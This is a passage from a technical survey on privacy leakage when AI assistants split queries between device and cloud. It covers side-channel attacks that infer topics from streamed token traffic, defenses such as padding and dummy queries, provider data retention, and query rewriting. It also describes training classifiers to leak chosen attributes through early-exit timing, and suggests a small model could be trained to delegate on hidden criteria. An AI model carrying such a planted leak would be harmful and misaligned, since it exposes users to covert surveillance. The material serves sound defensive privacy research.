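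Protection was just as uneven among live services that already batched tokens. Batching did little to protect Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Plus. The attack scored 91% against Claude 3 Haiku, which sent an estimated 6 tokens at a time, and still scored 84% against Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55. These companies probably batched tokens to send fewer network messages, with privacy as a side effect.

Packet injection delivers every real token on time but produces two to three times as much traffic. The simulation inserted an average of two dummy packets, sized like real ones, in each normal gap between packets. A classifier that used only packet sizes then scored 72% instead of 90% on Grok 3 mini, and 71% instead of 88% on Microsoft's DeepSeek-R1. Its score on Gemini 1.5 Flash did not change.

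Zhang, Wu and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a simpler method, inserting copies of real packets at random positions. Adding up to 20% more packets had little effect in most of their tests, but adding 100% more reduced the classifier's accuracy at choosing among ten topics to between 12% and 39%. They do not say whether they retrained the classifier on the disguised traffic, as a determined observer would, so these figures may overstate how well the defence works.

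### What providers have deployed

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and AI services, added random padding in March 2024 after the first text-reconstruction attack. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers of their own attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined, and several never replied. This record ends in November 2025, and the 2026 traffic benchmark can't show how well the commercial fixes still work because it used the researchers' own server.

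OpenAI's fix adds an "obfuscation" field to each streamed message and fills it with random text of varying length. Microsoft copied this for the models it hosts, and Mistral added a similar field called "p". Microsoft no longer considers the remaining risk on its own service a practical threat. That seems plausible given the precision figures above, but Microsoft is judging its own fix, and its employees McDonald and Bar Or add that better attacks could change this assessment.

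The chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves are better protected because they combine batching with padding. Zhang, Deng and colleagues consider such measures largely effective against attacks that reconstruct dialogue from packet sizes. Their own attack relied on broader patterns of activity, and padding each token does little to hide those patterns.

Other companies' applications can lose the provider's protection if they forward tokens one at a time. Zhang, Wu and colleagues identified the medical topic 73% of the time on the GPT-4o API and 92% of the time on a chatbot built on the same model with a common web framework. Developers could fix this, but popular frameworks have no built-in support for padding, and adding a non-standard field to an API can break other software.

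### Changing the text instead

An application can also disguise its traffic by rewording the prompt, without changing the network software. In the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, rewording cut the accuracy of identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, reduced it to between 75% and 89%.

In both cases the classifier was trained on traffic with the original settings. An observer who knew about the rewording could retrain it on new examples and would probably recover some of the lost accuracy. The test also measured only how well rewording hides which model is in use, and most users care more about hiding the subject of their question.

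### One padded block

Turning off streaming removes most of the detail from the traffic, and Microsoft recommends non-streaming models to users worried about this attack. Suppose answers can have up to 4,096 tokens, and the server waits until each answer is complete, pads it to the next multiple of 512 tokens, and sends it as one block. Only eight lengths are possible, so the length reveals at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits on average. The exact number of tokens could reveal up to 12 bits, and a streamed answer could reveal far more.

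With eight possible padded sizes, an answer's size reveals less than three bits on average when some sizes are more common than others. If half of all answers fit into 512 tokens, a quarter need 1,024, and an eighth each need 1,536 and 2,048, the average is 1.75 bits. A rare size reveals more. If only 1% of answers reach the largest size, seeing one gives the observer about 6.6 bits. The server also has to pad the bytes to eight fixed sizes, since 512 long tokens take up more space than 512 short ones.

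Padding answers to a multiple of 512 tokens adds very little data. If lengths are spread evenly within each step of 512, the average answer carries about 256 tokens of padding, or a little over a kilobyte. The delay from holding each answer until it is complete is a bigger problem. At 50 tokens per second, a user waits six seconds for the first word of a 300-token answer and 80 seconds for the first word of a 4,000-token answer.

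Processing time can also reveal the answer length that padding hides. At 50 tokens per second, a 300-token answer and a 400-token answer both fill a 512-token block, but the second arrives two seconds later. The server could hold every such block until 10.24 seconds have passed, the time it would take to generate 512 tokens. Timing would then reveal nothing more than the block size does, provided that the server never falls behind. The observer would still see the length of the request and when the user sent it. The device would have to send dummy queries to hide whether the user had made a real request.

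### Sending at a fixed rate

Streaming can be safe if every packet has the same size and leaves on a fixed schedule, with dummy bytes whenever there is no text to send. Researchers developed this approach to hide which website someone is visiting. BuFLO, an early version, sends fixed-size packets at a fixed rate for at least a set time. Tamaraw uses a separate rate for each direction and pads the total to a multiple of a set block size.

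Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026) report in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* that BuFLO increases bandwidth use by over 100%. Tamaraw increased bandwidth use by 135% and delay by 78% on Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers to hide who is visiting which site. Walkie-Talkie, which disguises bursts of traffic, adds less, about 31% to bandwidth use and 34% to delay. WTF-PAD, which fills gaps with dummy packets, adds less than 60% to bandwidth use, but newer classifiers can identify sites behind it with over 90% accuracy.

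These percentages don't carry over directly to chatbots, because text takes up so little data. A server that sent a 200-byte packet every 50 milliseconds for a minute would send 240 kilobytes, which is 120 times the size of a 2,000-character answer but much less than a minute of video. The fixed duration is a harder problem, because short answers would keep the connection busy for the whole minute, and any answer that needed a second minute would stand out. McDonald and Bar Or prefer packet injection to constant timing because it doesn't delay the tokens.

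### Shaping traffic with a privacy guarantee

Sabzi, Vora and colleagues (2023) tried to get a formal privacy guarantee without sending traffic at a constant rate. Their system, *NetShaper*, applies differential privacy to the number of bytes sent over the network, whereas AVEC applies it to the words of a query and to the delegation bit. At fixed intervals, NetShaper measures the queue of data waiting to be sent, adds random noise to that measurement, and sends the resulting number of bytes. If that number is larger than the queue, dummy bytes make up the difference. If it is smaller, the remaining data waits for the next interval. Encryption makes real and dummy bytes look the same.

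The guarantee covers any two streams of traffic that differ by at most Δ bytes within a set window of time. For each interval, the noise has a standard deviation of

σ = (Δ / ε) · √(2 ln(1.25 / δ))

where ε is the privacy budget and δ is the small probability that the guarantee fails. If two chatbot answers could differ by 2,000 bytes, with ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, σ would be about 10,600 bytes in every interval. That is several times the size of the answer, so for short texts a constant rate may be just as cheap.

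The privacy loss, ε, also grows with time. In the video tests, a setting with ε = 1 for a five-second window reached ε = 8.9 over a five-minute video and 38.8 over an hour. Longer intervals reduce the loss but add delay. Small responses took 30 milliseconds on average with 10-millisecond intervals and 77 milliseconds with 100-millisecond intervals.

In practice, much less noise was enough. Without protection, Sabzi and colleagues' best classifier identified videos with 99% accuracy, but it failed on a set of 40 videos even when ε was as high as 1,000. Sending traffic at a fixed rate reduced its accuracy to 2.5%, the same as random guessing. The researchers acknowledge that even ε = 200 gives no meaningful formal guarantee, since it allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of about 10⁸⁷. At that setting the defence, like random padding, depends on nobody building a better classifier.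 They tested the defence only on video and web pages, so its performance on streamed language-model answers is unknown.

### How much leakage a given cost can remove

Two theoretical papers from 2026 ask whether a cheap and complete defence is possible. Liu, Cheng and Liu consider an observer who is trying to tell two equally likely activities apart. Let d be the difference between the two activities in some traffic measurement, s the most that the defence shifts that measurement on average, and ρ the share of the remaining difference that reaches the observer. With suitable scaling, the best classifier's accuracy is at least

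1/2 + ρ(d − 2s) / 4

If d = 1, s = 0.2 and ρ = 0.8, the observer is right at least 62% of the time. The result applies only when 2s is smaller than d, meaning the defence is too weak to close the gap between the two activities. It therefore proves that weak defences leak. The title's claim that leakage is inevitable also depends on the assumption that strong defences are impractical in real systems.

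Repeated observation makes a small leak worse. If the same person repeats an action many times and the observations are independent, the observer's error rate falls exponentially. The paper also states that the information grows in proportion to the number of sessions, but this can't continue indefinitely because a yes-or-no fact contains at most one bit.

The second paper, *Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), is by an overlapping team and calculates the least leakage possible for a given amount of distortion. It proves that adding distortion has diminishing returns and that a finite amount reduces leakage to zero. For two equally likely activities, moving each one's traffic halfway towards the other's is usually enough to do this.

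They then measured three website defences against the curve. WTF-PAD and Front add dummy packets by fixed rules that don't aim to make different sites' traffic follow a common pattern. Their distortion was 84% and 89%, respectively, of the amount that could have removed all leakage, but each still leaked about 0.03 bits more than the minimum possible at its level of distortion. TrafficSliver, which splits traffic across several routes, used 46% of that amount and leaked 0.124 bits more than its minimum.

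The measurements used only the gaps between packets, for five pairs of websites chosen because they were easy to tell apart. The curve expresses overhead as statistical distortion, so a provider would still have to work out how many bytes and milliseconds a given point represents.

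## What the choice between local and remote processing gives away

Even if padding made every transmission look the same, a network observer would still see when the device contacted the cloud. Traffic suggests that a query was hard if the assistant sends only hard queries to the cloud. If the assistant instead keeps sensitive queries on the device, as it would the Okafor query, the lack of traffic suggests that the query was sensitive.

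Silence is informative only if the observer knows that there was a query. If a sensor takes a reading every few seconds, the observer can tell that each quiet interval contains a reading the sensor did not send. People type at irregular times, so a quiet minute on a phone usually means that nobody asked anything, and the observer would need some other sign of activity. An AI agent working through a long task is more like the sensor, since it takes one step after another.

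### How current systems decide

Huang and colleagues compared four ways of deciding which model to use. In two, a separate program chooses the model, either once for the whole task or again at every step. In the other two, the small model decides either when to hand a step to the large model or when to ask it for advice and then act on its own.

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeWise*, trained a small model to make this decision while it works on coding tasks. The model first learns the format of a delegation from examples. It then practises on tasks, earning nothing for a failed attempt and the following reward for a success that used C cloud calls:

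reward = 1 + 1 / (1 + 0.1 · C)

A success with five calls earns 1.67, and one with ten calls earns 1.5. A second model also reviews each decision, so the small model learns which steps are worth delegating as well as how many. The share of delegated steps settled at around 40%, and the researchers chose their final version at that point. On one benchmark, 43% of the delegated steps wrote or edited files and 32% read or searched them, so a call to the cloud hints at what the agent is doing.

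EdgeWise worked best when the device sent the full history of the task with each delegated step. The upload then grows with everything the agent has done since the last call, so its size gives some indication of how many steps ran locally. In another version, GPT-5.4-mini processes the history before each step to choose whether the step runs on the device or in the cloud. GPT-5.4-mini itself runs in the cloud, so a remote company receives the history even when the step runs on the device.

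Neither team treats the decision as a leak. Shi and colleagues measure success and cost, and Huang and colleagues count only the sensitive items that the cloud model receives. In *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, Chen (2026) found only one proposal, AVEC, that randomises the choice between local and remote processing.

### How much the decision reveals

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what a network observer can learn from a language-model assistant's choice between device and cloud. The closest evidence comes from sensors that run small classifiers and from services that choose between two cloud models.

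Kannan, Feamster and Hoffmann (2023), in *Prediction Privacy in Distributed Multi-Exit Neural Networks*, studied sensors that split a neural network with a server. The sensor runs the first part of the network and stops if it is confident enough in its answer. Otherwise it sends its intermediate results to the server, and an observer can see that it sent data even though the data is encrypted. One speech classifier stopped on the device 62% of the time when it recognised the word "on", but only 33% of the time for "off". An observer who initially thought the two words equally likely and saw no transmission should be 65% sure that the word was "on".

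Sensor readings usually come in runs, such as several minutes of walking, so the observer can combine neighbouring decisions. With blocks of ten decisions, Kannan and colleagues' attack correctly inferred the most common prediction in a block 1.85 times as often as random guessing, on average across ten tasks. For each task, they tried 21 sending rates and kept the one that leaked most, so this average reflects the worst cases. An attacker without access to the network or its training data still did 1.56 times as well as guessing.

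Chen's data are closer to an assistant's queries. He ran about 1.7 million real chat requests through programs that choose between a cheap and an expensive model, and asked what an administrator with a usage log could learn from the choices alone. With RouteLLM, an open-source program of this kind, 19% of medical requests went to the expensive model, compared with 52% of other requests of similar length. Requests about self-harm went there 19 percentage points less often than comparable ones, and sexual requests 10 points more often. Both models were in the cloud, but a device that used RouteLLM to decide which requests to send there would keep most medical questions local.

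Chen also tried to identify people who often ask medical questions, using only how many of their first 20 requests went to the expensive model. The AUC was 0.71, which means that a random frequent asker would be ranked above a random person who never asks about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The medical results are exploratory, because only about 70% of the requests that a language model labelled as medical actually were, below the 85% minimum Chen had set.

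The leak can also be deliberate. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing the Exit*, trained image classifiers so that processing tended to stop at a particular layer for pictures with a chosen attribute. A cloud company could supply an age-estimation model built this way and detect pictures of white men from the processing time, without seeing the pictures or the results. The attack had an average F1 score of 0.73, and accuracy on the main task fell by less than 1.3%. They did not test delegation, but the same company often supplies both the small and large models, and it could in principle train the small model to delegate according to something other than difficulty.

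### Why a fixed rule cannot be differentially private

Gaikwad proves two results about the delegation bit. The first concerns deterministic rules, which always make the same decision for the same query. Let G(q) be 1 if the device delegates query q and 0 if it does not. Suppose that q and q′ differ in one protected item, such as the doctor's name, and that G(q) = 1 while G(q′) = 0. For the outcome "delegated", differential privacy requires

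Pr[G(q) = 1] ≤ e^ε · Pr[G(q′) = 1] + δ

The left side is 1 and the probability on the right is 0, so the condition becomes 1 ≤ δ for every finite ε. A δ of 1 would allow the guarantee to fail every time.

Any rule that ignores the protected items passes this test, including always delegating and never delegating. But most practical rules compare a score with a threshold, and changing "Okafor" to "Mensah" could push a borderline query across it. The theorem doesn't measure how often that happens, so a rule fails whether its decision changes for one pair of queries in a million or for half of them.

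Kannan and colleagues prove a similar result for sequences of inputs. If a deterministic rule stops locally on some inputs from every class and sends others to the cloud, the inputs can be ordered so that an observer can recover the most common class in every block. They built such a sequence from pictures of clothing, and their attack recovered all of the predictions, even though they had tuned the rule to stop equally often for each class over the long run.

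### What randomising the decision costs

Gaikwad's second result is the tanh(ε/2) limit on an observer's advantage when the device uses randomised response. It follows from p = e^ε / (e^ε + 1), the probability of keeping the true bit:

p − (1 − p) = (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2)

When the two possibilities are equally likely, the observer's best guess is right with probability 1/2 plus half the advantage. The table applies this to 100 queries, 66 of which need the cloud, about the share that devices in AVEC's simulation delegated. It assumes that the device acts on the randomised bit.

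| ε | True decision kept | Observer's advantage | Need the cloud but stay local | Sent without needing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.05 | 31 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 18 | 9 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.91 | 3 | 2 |

The two kinds of error harm the user in different ways. At ε = 1, 18 queries get a weaker answer from the small model. Another 9 go to the provider although the device could have handled them, and some of these may be sensitive queries that were meant to stay local. In those cases, the device gives the provider the query text in order to hide one bit from the network observer.

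The loss in quality from randomizing decisions depends on how good the original decisions were. On a benchmark that Chen used, RouteLLM did slightly worse than random choice with the same number of expensive calls, and replacing half of its decisions with coin tosses raised accuracy from 64% to 65%. EdgeWise's decisions were better. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, its trained model solved 72% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 66% for agents that delegated random steps and 19% for the small model alone. Huang and colleagues also found a gap of only 1 to 4 points when they moved the same number of cloud calls to random steps. Agents probably tolerate random delegation well because a later step can repair a bad one, whereas someone who asks a single question about tramadol has no later step to correct a bad answer.

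Randomised response protects people less when they ask many questions. It multiplies any difference in delegation rates between two kinds of query by tanh(ε/2). Chen's coin tosses left the true decision in place 75% of the time, which corresponds to ε = ln 3 and a factor of 0.5, so the gap for medical requests fell from 33 points to 16. But the AUC for identifying frequent medical askers after 20 requests fell only from 0.72 to 0.69, because the effect of the coin tosses partly averages out over 20 requests while the person's interest in medicine stays the same.

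Gaikwad's simulated users each had a total privacy budget between 1 and 2 for ten queries. If every delegation bit used ε = 1, the budget would run out after one or two queries. Spreading a budget of 1 over all ten queries gives each bit ε = 0.1. At that level, 47 of the 100 decisions in the table are wrong, and none of the budget is left for masking names.

Chen found that holding each user's delegation rate constant can still leak information about individual decisions. His strictest version sent exactly half of each user's requests to the expensive model by following the program's decision for one request, sending the next request to the other model, and repeating the pattern. The total then revealed nothing after an even number of requests, but anyone with the ordered log could read every other decision unchanged. An attack based on those decisions had an AUC of 0.73 after 20 requests.

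### AVEC's promise to hide the bit from the network

The tanh bound applies to a bit that the device reports, but a network observer doesn't need the report because it can see whether packets left the device. If the device reports a randomised "no" and then sends the query anyway, it hides the decision only from people who rely on the report.

Gaikwad promises "randomized protection for the delegation bit" against network observers, but excludes side-channel leakage from the threat model. These positions are compatible only if the device acts on the randomised bit and nothing else about the packets reveals the original decision. Gaikwad doesn't state the first condition, and AVEC has no mechanism to ensure the second.

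The decision rule in AVEC's simulation also conflicts with the theorem about fixed rules. The device answers a query locally, using no privacy budget, if a confidence score reaches 0.8. AVEC adds noise when it calculates the budget, but queries answered locally skip that step. An observer who knows that there was a query can learn as much from the absence of traffic as from its presence, so a local answer should use budget too.

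Kannan and colleagues randomised whether the sensor sends a reading or stops. Their method tilts the probabilities towards whichever option a confidence-based rule would choose. With the maximum tilt and a target of stopping half the time, the sensor stops with probability 0.75 if the rule favours stopping and 0.25 if it doesn't, the same odds as randomised response at ε = ln 3. The tilt shrinks by a tenth each time the prediction repeats, because the attack exploits long runs, and recovers when the prediction changes. The sensor must also meet a quota of stops in every window of 5 to 20 readings.

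In tests, this method leaked no more than sending at random, within statistical error, and was more accurate at over 90% of the sending rates. The formal bound is weaker because it covers the method without quotas and loosens as the sequence gets longer. A language-model assistant could copy the approach, but it would still send some queries the user wanted to keep on the device.

### What a dummy query has to imitate

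Dummy queries avoid both kinds of error. The device delegates whenever it needs to, and sometimes sends a fake query when it answers locally. In the earlier example, where 66 of 100 queries are delegated, if the device sends a fake query for half of its local answers, the observer sees 83 transmissions, each with about an 80% probability of being real. But in the other 17 cases the device sends nothing, so the observer can be certain that it answered locally. If the device keeps sensitive queries local, those are the cases that most need protection.

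The device therefore has to send a dummy request for every local answer. This adds 34 requests per 100 queries, or about 52% more cloud traffic, but no query goes to the wrong model. If the observer can't tell dummies from real requests, its advantage is zero. The observer still learns when the user asked something, unless the device also sends dummies when nobody is using it.

A perfect dummy must go to the same server as a real query, be about as long, and leave at the right moment. Matching the length means allowing for the earlier conversation, which real requests often include. If the device tries the small model first and delegates only after two seconds of work, a dummy that leaves immediately is easy to spot. Kannan and colleagues describe a system that can start uploading before the small model has finished, and sends a second message to cancel if the server's help is unnecessary.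 An observer can tell from the cancellation which queries the device answered locally.

The answer to a dummy query is harder to fake than the request, because the sizes and timing of its packets depend on the text, as the attack by McDonald and Bar Or showed. The simplest solution is to send a real question on a harmless subject and let the large model answer it. The questions then need to be as varied as the user's own, since an observer could install the same app and learn the traffic patterns of a short list. They also need follow-ups, because if real conversations last five turns and every dummy ends after one, the observer can tell them apart by counting turns. Dummy traffic is easier to produce when the service already sends answers in padded blocks, because it only has to match the number of blocks and the delay.

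Dummies can also reveal local activity to the provider. Without them, the provider doesn't know about queries that the device answers locally. If it can recognise the dummies, it learns when each of those queries happened. A cooperative provider could save money if the device labelled dummies inside the encrypted connection and the provider replayed old traffic in response, but the labels would let it recognise them. To hide local queries from the provider as well, the device has to write fake questions that pass for the user's own, which the provider may then store as facts about the user.

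## What the provider learns from readable queries, and how far rewriting helps

A provider that receives a query as text can read it directly, without guessing from packet sizes or missing traffic, and usually knows which account sent it. A trusted model on the device can rewrite the query before sending it, which removes most names. Rewriting works less well on ordinary details that together identify someone. The main studies also test it on one query at a time, while a provider can link months of queries to one account.

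### What arrives with the text

According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the information in a ChatGPT account can include the user's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information. With each request, OpenAI also collects the internet address, the time, and details of the browser and device, and it works out the user's general location from the address. OpenAI can therefore link a query to a named user even if rewriting has removed every personal detail from the text.

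OpenAI also records which ads people on its Free and Go plans view, and it receives data from advertisers, such as purchases. It uses the current chat to choose ads, and past chats too if a European user has agreed to personalised ads. OpenAI promises in its *US privacy policy* (2026) not to process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users, but users can't check whether it keeps that promise.

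Neither policy covers the API. If another company's assistant forwards queries through its own server, OpenAI may see only that company's account and address. But then the company has the users' details and can keep its own logs.

### How long providers keep it

The retention periods below come from the providers' own documents. OpenAI's periods are in its European policy and its data guide for developers, and Anthropic's periods for Claude are in *How long do you store my data?*. Google's *Gemini* page gives the default period for its assistant. A notice from Google (2025) gives the other two Gemini periods, and a 2026 summary by the website Terms.Law repeats them.

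| Service | Usual period | Longer periods |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Legal duties, security, banned content |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in logs that OpenAI checks for abuse | Legal duties, security; some features store data until the customer deletes it |
| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | 2 years if automated systems flag the chat; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training |
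| Gemini | 18 months, or 72 hours if the user turns off saved activity | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

Deleting a Gemini chat does not delete the copy that a reviewer has seen, because Google stores that copy separately from the account. In its May 2026 notice, Google (2026) states that even when saved activity is off, human reviewers may still review chats to help protect the company, its users and the public.

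Businesses can ask for zero data retention, under which the provider does not log their prompts and answers. OpenAI has to approve each customer and can withdraw the option for particular models after giving written notice. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept all prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for customers with zero retention, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Its staff can't read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that automated systems have flagged. This matters for delegation because a device sends its hardest queries to the cloud, and Anthropic requires retention for its strongest models.

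All of these deletion periods allow exceptions for legal duties. In May 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order applied to new chats until that September. Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court* reports a later order to hand over 20 million "de-identified" logs in a copyright case, down from an initial 120 million. How well de-identification protects the people in those logs depends on what a reader can work out from the remaining text.

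### What a model can infer without names

Language models are fairly good at guessing facts about an author. Staab and colleagues tested models on 520 real Reddit profiles in a 2024 experiment, summarised in *SPARC* (2026). They found that the models could infer personal attributes from the text without having memorised it in training. Removing names and cities doesn't prevent this, because a model can, for example, recognise a city from a landmark. *Beyond PII* (2025) reports that tools for removing personal details do little about such indirect clues.

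In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested this on the kind of data a provider has. They collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the original 1.24 million messages contained personal information, most often about work, education or daily habits. People rarely stated their age or gender outright.

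The researchers removed messages in which users described their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, to infer three attributes from the remaining messages.

| Attribute | Always guessing the most common group | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age group (four options) | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The scores are F1 averages, weighted by group size. The country result is probably less impressive than it looks. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that they removed named entities, such as places and organisations. But the detector described in their methods section only counted these entities, and the filter did not look for locations. A message asking for a plumber in Lagos could therefore have stayed in the data. Brazilians were also identifiable because they wrote in Portuguese.

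The paper also reports that the model typically identified gender from the first 5% of a history. That figure covers only the users whose gender the model got right, and two thirds of the volunteers were men. A model that labelled everyone a man would be right about every man from the first message. This model leaned towards that label. It correctly classified 89% of the men but only half of the women, often because it classified technical questions as male. It also failed to identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

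A provider can learn a lot about some users from text in which they don't describe themselves, but it can't easily tell which of its guesses are wrong. Wrong guesses can still harm people if the provider acts on them, for example by using them to choose which job adverts to show.

### Rewriting the query on the device

*PAPILLON* is the usual baseline for rewriting. Its local model writes a less revealing prompt, then adapts the remote model's answer to the original query.

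Researchers usually measure the leak as the share of listed private items that reach the provider:

leakage = (listed items that appear in the rewritten prompt) / (all listed items)

Suppose the list for the example query contains "Dr Okafor" and "Northgate Clinic". A rewrite that keeps the clinic but not the doctor has a leakage of 50%. The rewrite "Is it safe to take tramadol with citalopram?" contains neither, so its leakage is zero.

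PAPILLON tests its system on real queries from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. The queries involve job and visa applications, financial and company matters, and pasted emails, chosen because people tend to include names in them. A language model marked the private items, about three per query. The test used 237 queries, with Llama-3.1-8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the remote one.

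| Method | Answers at least as good as the original | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Full query to GPT-4o-mini | 88.2% | 100% |
| Private items deleted, rest to GPT-4o-mini | 77.2% | 0% |
| PAPILLON, first version of its instructions | 71.8% | 17.4% |
| PAPILLON, tuned instructions | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 81.5% | 0% |

"The original" is ChatGPT's answer in the WildChat conversation, and GPT-4o-mini judged which answer was better. For tuning, a program tried many wordings of the local model's instructions on other queries and kept the best.

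The 7.5% figure is an average over items, so the share of queries that leak something can be higher. If every query had three private items and no query leaked more than one, 22.5% of queries would leak an item.

The last row of the table weakens the case for PAPILLON the most, because the local model did nearly as well alone, without revealing anything. The difference of four points is nine or ten queries out of 237. The judge isn't accurate enough to settle a gap this small, since human raters agreed with it only 65% to 71% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter model can already rewrite an email, so this dataset can't show much benefit from asking a stronger one, and the small gap doesn't mean that delegation is pointless.

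Some rewrites also failed to convey what the user wanted. In one case, the user wanted help rewording an email, but PAPILLON sent the remote model a question about cheap forms of transport.

A bigger problem is that the score covers only the categories the team chose, in which private details are easy to list. The team acknowledges that medical conditions and sexual preferences are also private but harder to extract. If "citalopram" were a third item on the list for the example query, the best useful rewrite would have a leakage of 33%, and a rewriter could only reach zero by making the question unanswerable. A rewriter can therefore get a low score while leaving in unlisted details that together identify the user, or while deleting facts that the remote model needs.

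### Ordinary details that identify someone together

Suppose a user writes, "I'm a midwife in my thirties in Millbrook and I've just started citalopram." There is no name to remove. But if Millbrook has 20,000 residents, one in 500 is a midwife, a quarter of midwives are in their thirties and one in 20 of those takes citalopram, the expected number of matching people is

20,000 × 1/500 × 1/4 × 1/20 = 0.5

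Anyone who finds a person matching this description has probably found the author.

The number of people who fit a description is the basis of k-anonymity, a privacy measure in which a larger k means a bigger crowd to hide in. Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, added it to PAPILLON. Their program finds the personal details in a rewritten query and puts them in order. A language model then estimates what fraction of people have each detail, given the earlier ones, and the program multiplies these fractions by the population. If it doesn't have enough information to choose a population, it uses 400 million, a figure for the world's English speakers. It then converts k to a score on a logarithmic scale:

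score = log₂(k) / log₂(400 million)

A crowd of 1,000 people scores 0.35, and a crowd of 100,000 scores 0.58.

The researchers collected 166 real queries in which people described themselves, some without standard identifiers. They used these queries to tune PAPILLON's instructions for six local models, rewarding good answers and a large k. They then tested the tuned instructions on the 237 PAPILLON queries. The table shows three of the six models, with k-anonymity on a scale of 0 to 100.

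| Local model | Answer quality | Leakage of listed items | k-anonymity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54 → 67 | 29% → 11% | 94.7 → 95.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75 → 83 | 25% → 36% | 96.0 → 94.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83 → 80 | 35% → 67% | 93.7 → 89.4 |

The k-anonymity score barely changed, even when the leakage of listed items nearly doubled. A score of 95 corresponds to a crowd of about 149 million people, so the program rated most rewritten queries as almost anonymous before tuning. Li, Yu and Hirschberg suggest that it often found nothing it could estimate and used the whole population instead. If so, tuning had almost no room to improve the reward.

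They also haven't checked the estimates against real population statistics. I think the measure is worth developing anyway, because it would detect that the midwife in Millbrook is identifiable, which a count of names would miss. So far there is no good evidence that rewriting for a larger k makes people harder to identify.

K-anonymity helps when the text is separated from the account, as in a public dataset, a court disclosure or a copy that Google's reviewers keep, or when a relay hides the account from the provider. A provider with the user's name and card number doesn't need to identify the midwife from her description. In that case, what matters is how much the query adds to what the provider already has.

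### Deciding which facts the question needs

Huang, Cao and Yang judge a detail by whether the remote model needs it for the task. This test comes from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits its context. In one of their examples, a user asks how to tell a partner about a father's schizophrenia, and mentions being out of work and living on savings. Their rewriter kept the schizophrenia, which the advice depends on, and dropped the unemployment.

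Their test set, DelegateCI-Bench, has 3,167 queries with every detail labelled as essential or non-essential. For most of the general queries, the researchers chose the details and labels first, then had one language model write a query using them. A second model labelled the finished query without seeing the first labels, and the researchers kept the query only if the two sets of labels agreed. They also included 345 real queries from WildChat. The 950 medical queries are exam questions to which a language model added personal details that don't affect the answer.

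Huang, Cao and Yang then trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to rewrite queries by trial and error. A rewrite earned −1 if it revealed even one non-essential detail. Otherwise, the reward was

reward = ρ^α · L

where ρ is the share of essential details that survive, α is a number between 0 and 1, and L falls below 1 if the rewrite is too long. Because α is below 1, the first few surviving details earn the most, which helps early in training. Both parts of the reward were necessary. Without the penalty, the share of general queries that leaked rose from 8% to 50%. Without the reward for essential details, the model kept only 30% of them in medical queries, down from 71%.

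The table shows the medical results. GPT-4o is the remote model, and methods that need a local model to write the final answer use Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Queries that leak a non-essential detail | Essential details kept | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full query to GPT-4o | Unprotected | All | 79.5% |
| Trained rewriter | 4.2% | 71.0% | 66.7% |
| Presidio, which removes standard identifiers | 1.8% | 95.3% | 64.2% |
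| PAPILLON | 46.7% | 61.7% | 49.2% |
| Local model alone | None | Nothing sent | 60.7% |

On medical questions, PAPILLON was less accurate than the local model alone and leaked private information in nearly half of the queries, so a method that works on emails can fail badly in another domain. The trained rewriter was more accurate than PAPILLON and leaked less, but it closed only about a third of the accuracy gap between the local model and GPT-4o.

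Presidio, a rule-based tool from Microsoft, replaces names, dates and similar items with placeholders. On the medical queries it leaked less than the trained rewriter and kept more of the essential facts, which is surprising because the paper presents this kind of filter as inadequate. The details added to the exam questions were probably mostly names, dates and places, which Presidio looks for. On the general queries, where the private details were more varied, Presidio leaked in 90% of cases and the trained rewriter in 8%.

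The final step, in which a local model writes the answer, may matter as much as the rewriting. With the same rewriter and remote model, accuracy on the medical queries was 41% when a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the final answer and 67% when Llama-3.1-8B did. The Presidio setup used GPT-4o's answer directly, which gave it a higher score than the trained rewriter had with either of the two smaller local models. A device with a weak model might do better to show the remote answer unchanged and add any personal details separately.

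These leak rates cover only details labelled in advance. Huang, Cao and Yang also had GPT-4o-mini look for any privacy problem in the rewrites, and it flagged 68% of their own model's rewrites and 76% of PAPILLON's, most often because several details together could identify the person. GPT-4o-mini may have been too strict, or may have counted facts that the task required, but the gap between 68% and single-digit leak rates shows how much the results depend on the definition of a leak.

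Rewriters also invent details. About 7% of the trained model's rewrites contained a sensitive detail that was not in the original query. One added a pet Chihuahua to a question about a child's heart. An invented dose or illness in the tramadol query could change the answer, so the local model should check the rewrite against the original before sending it.

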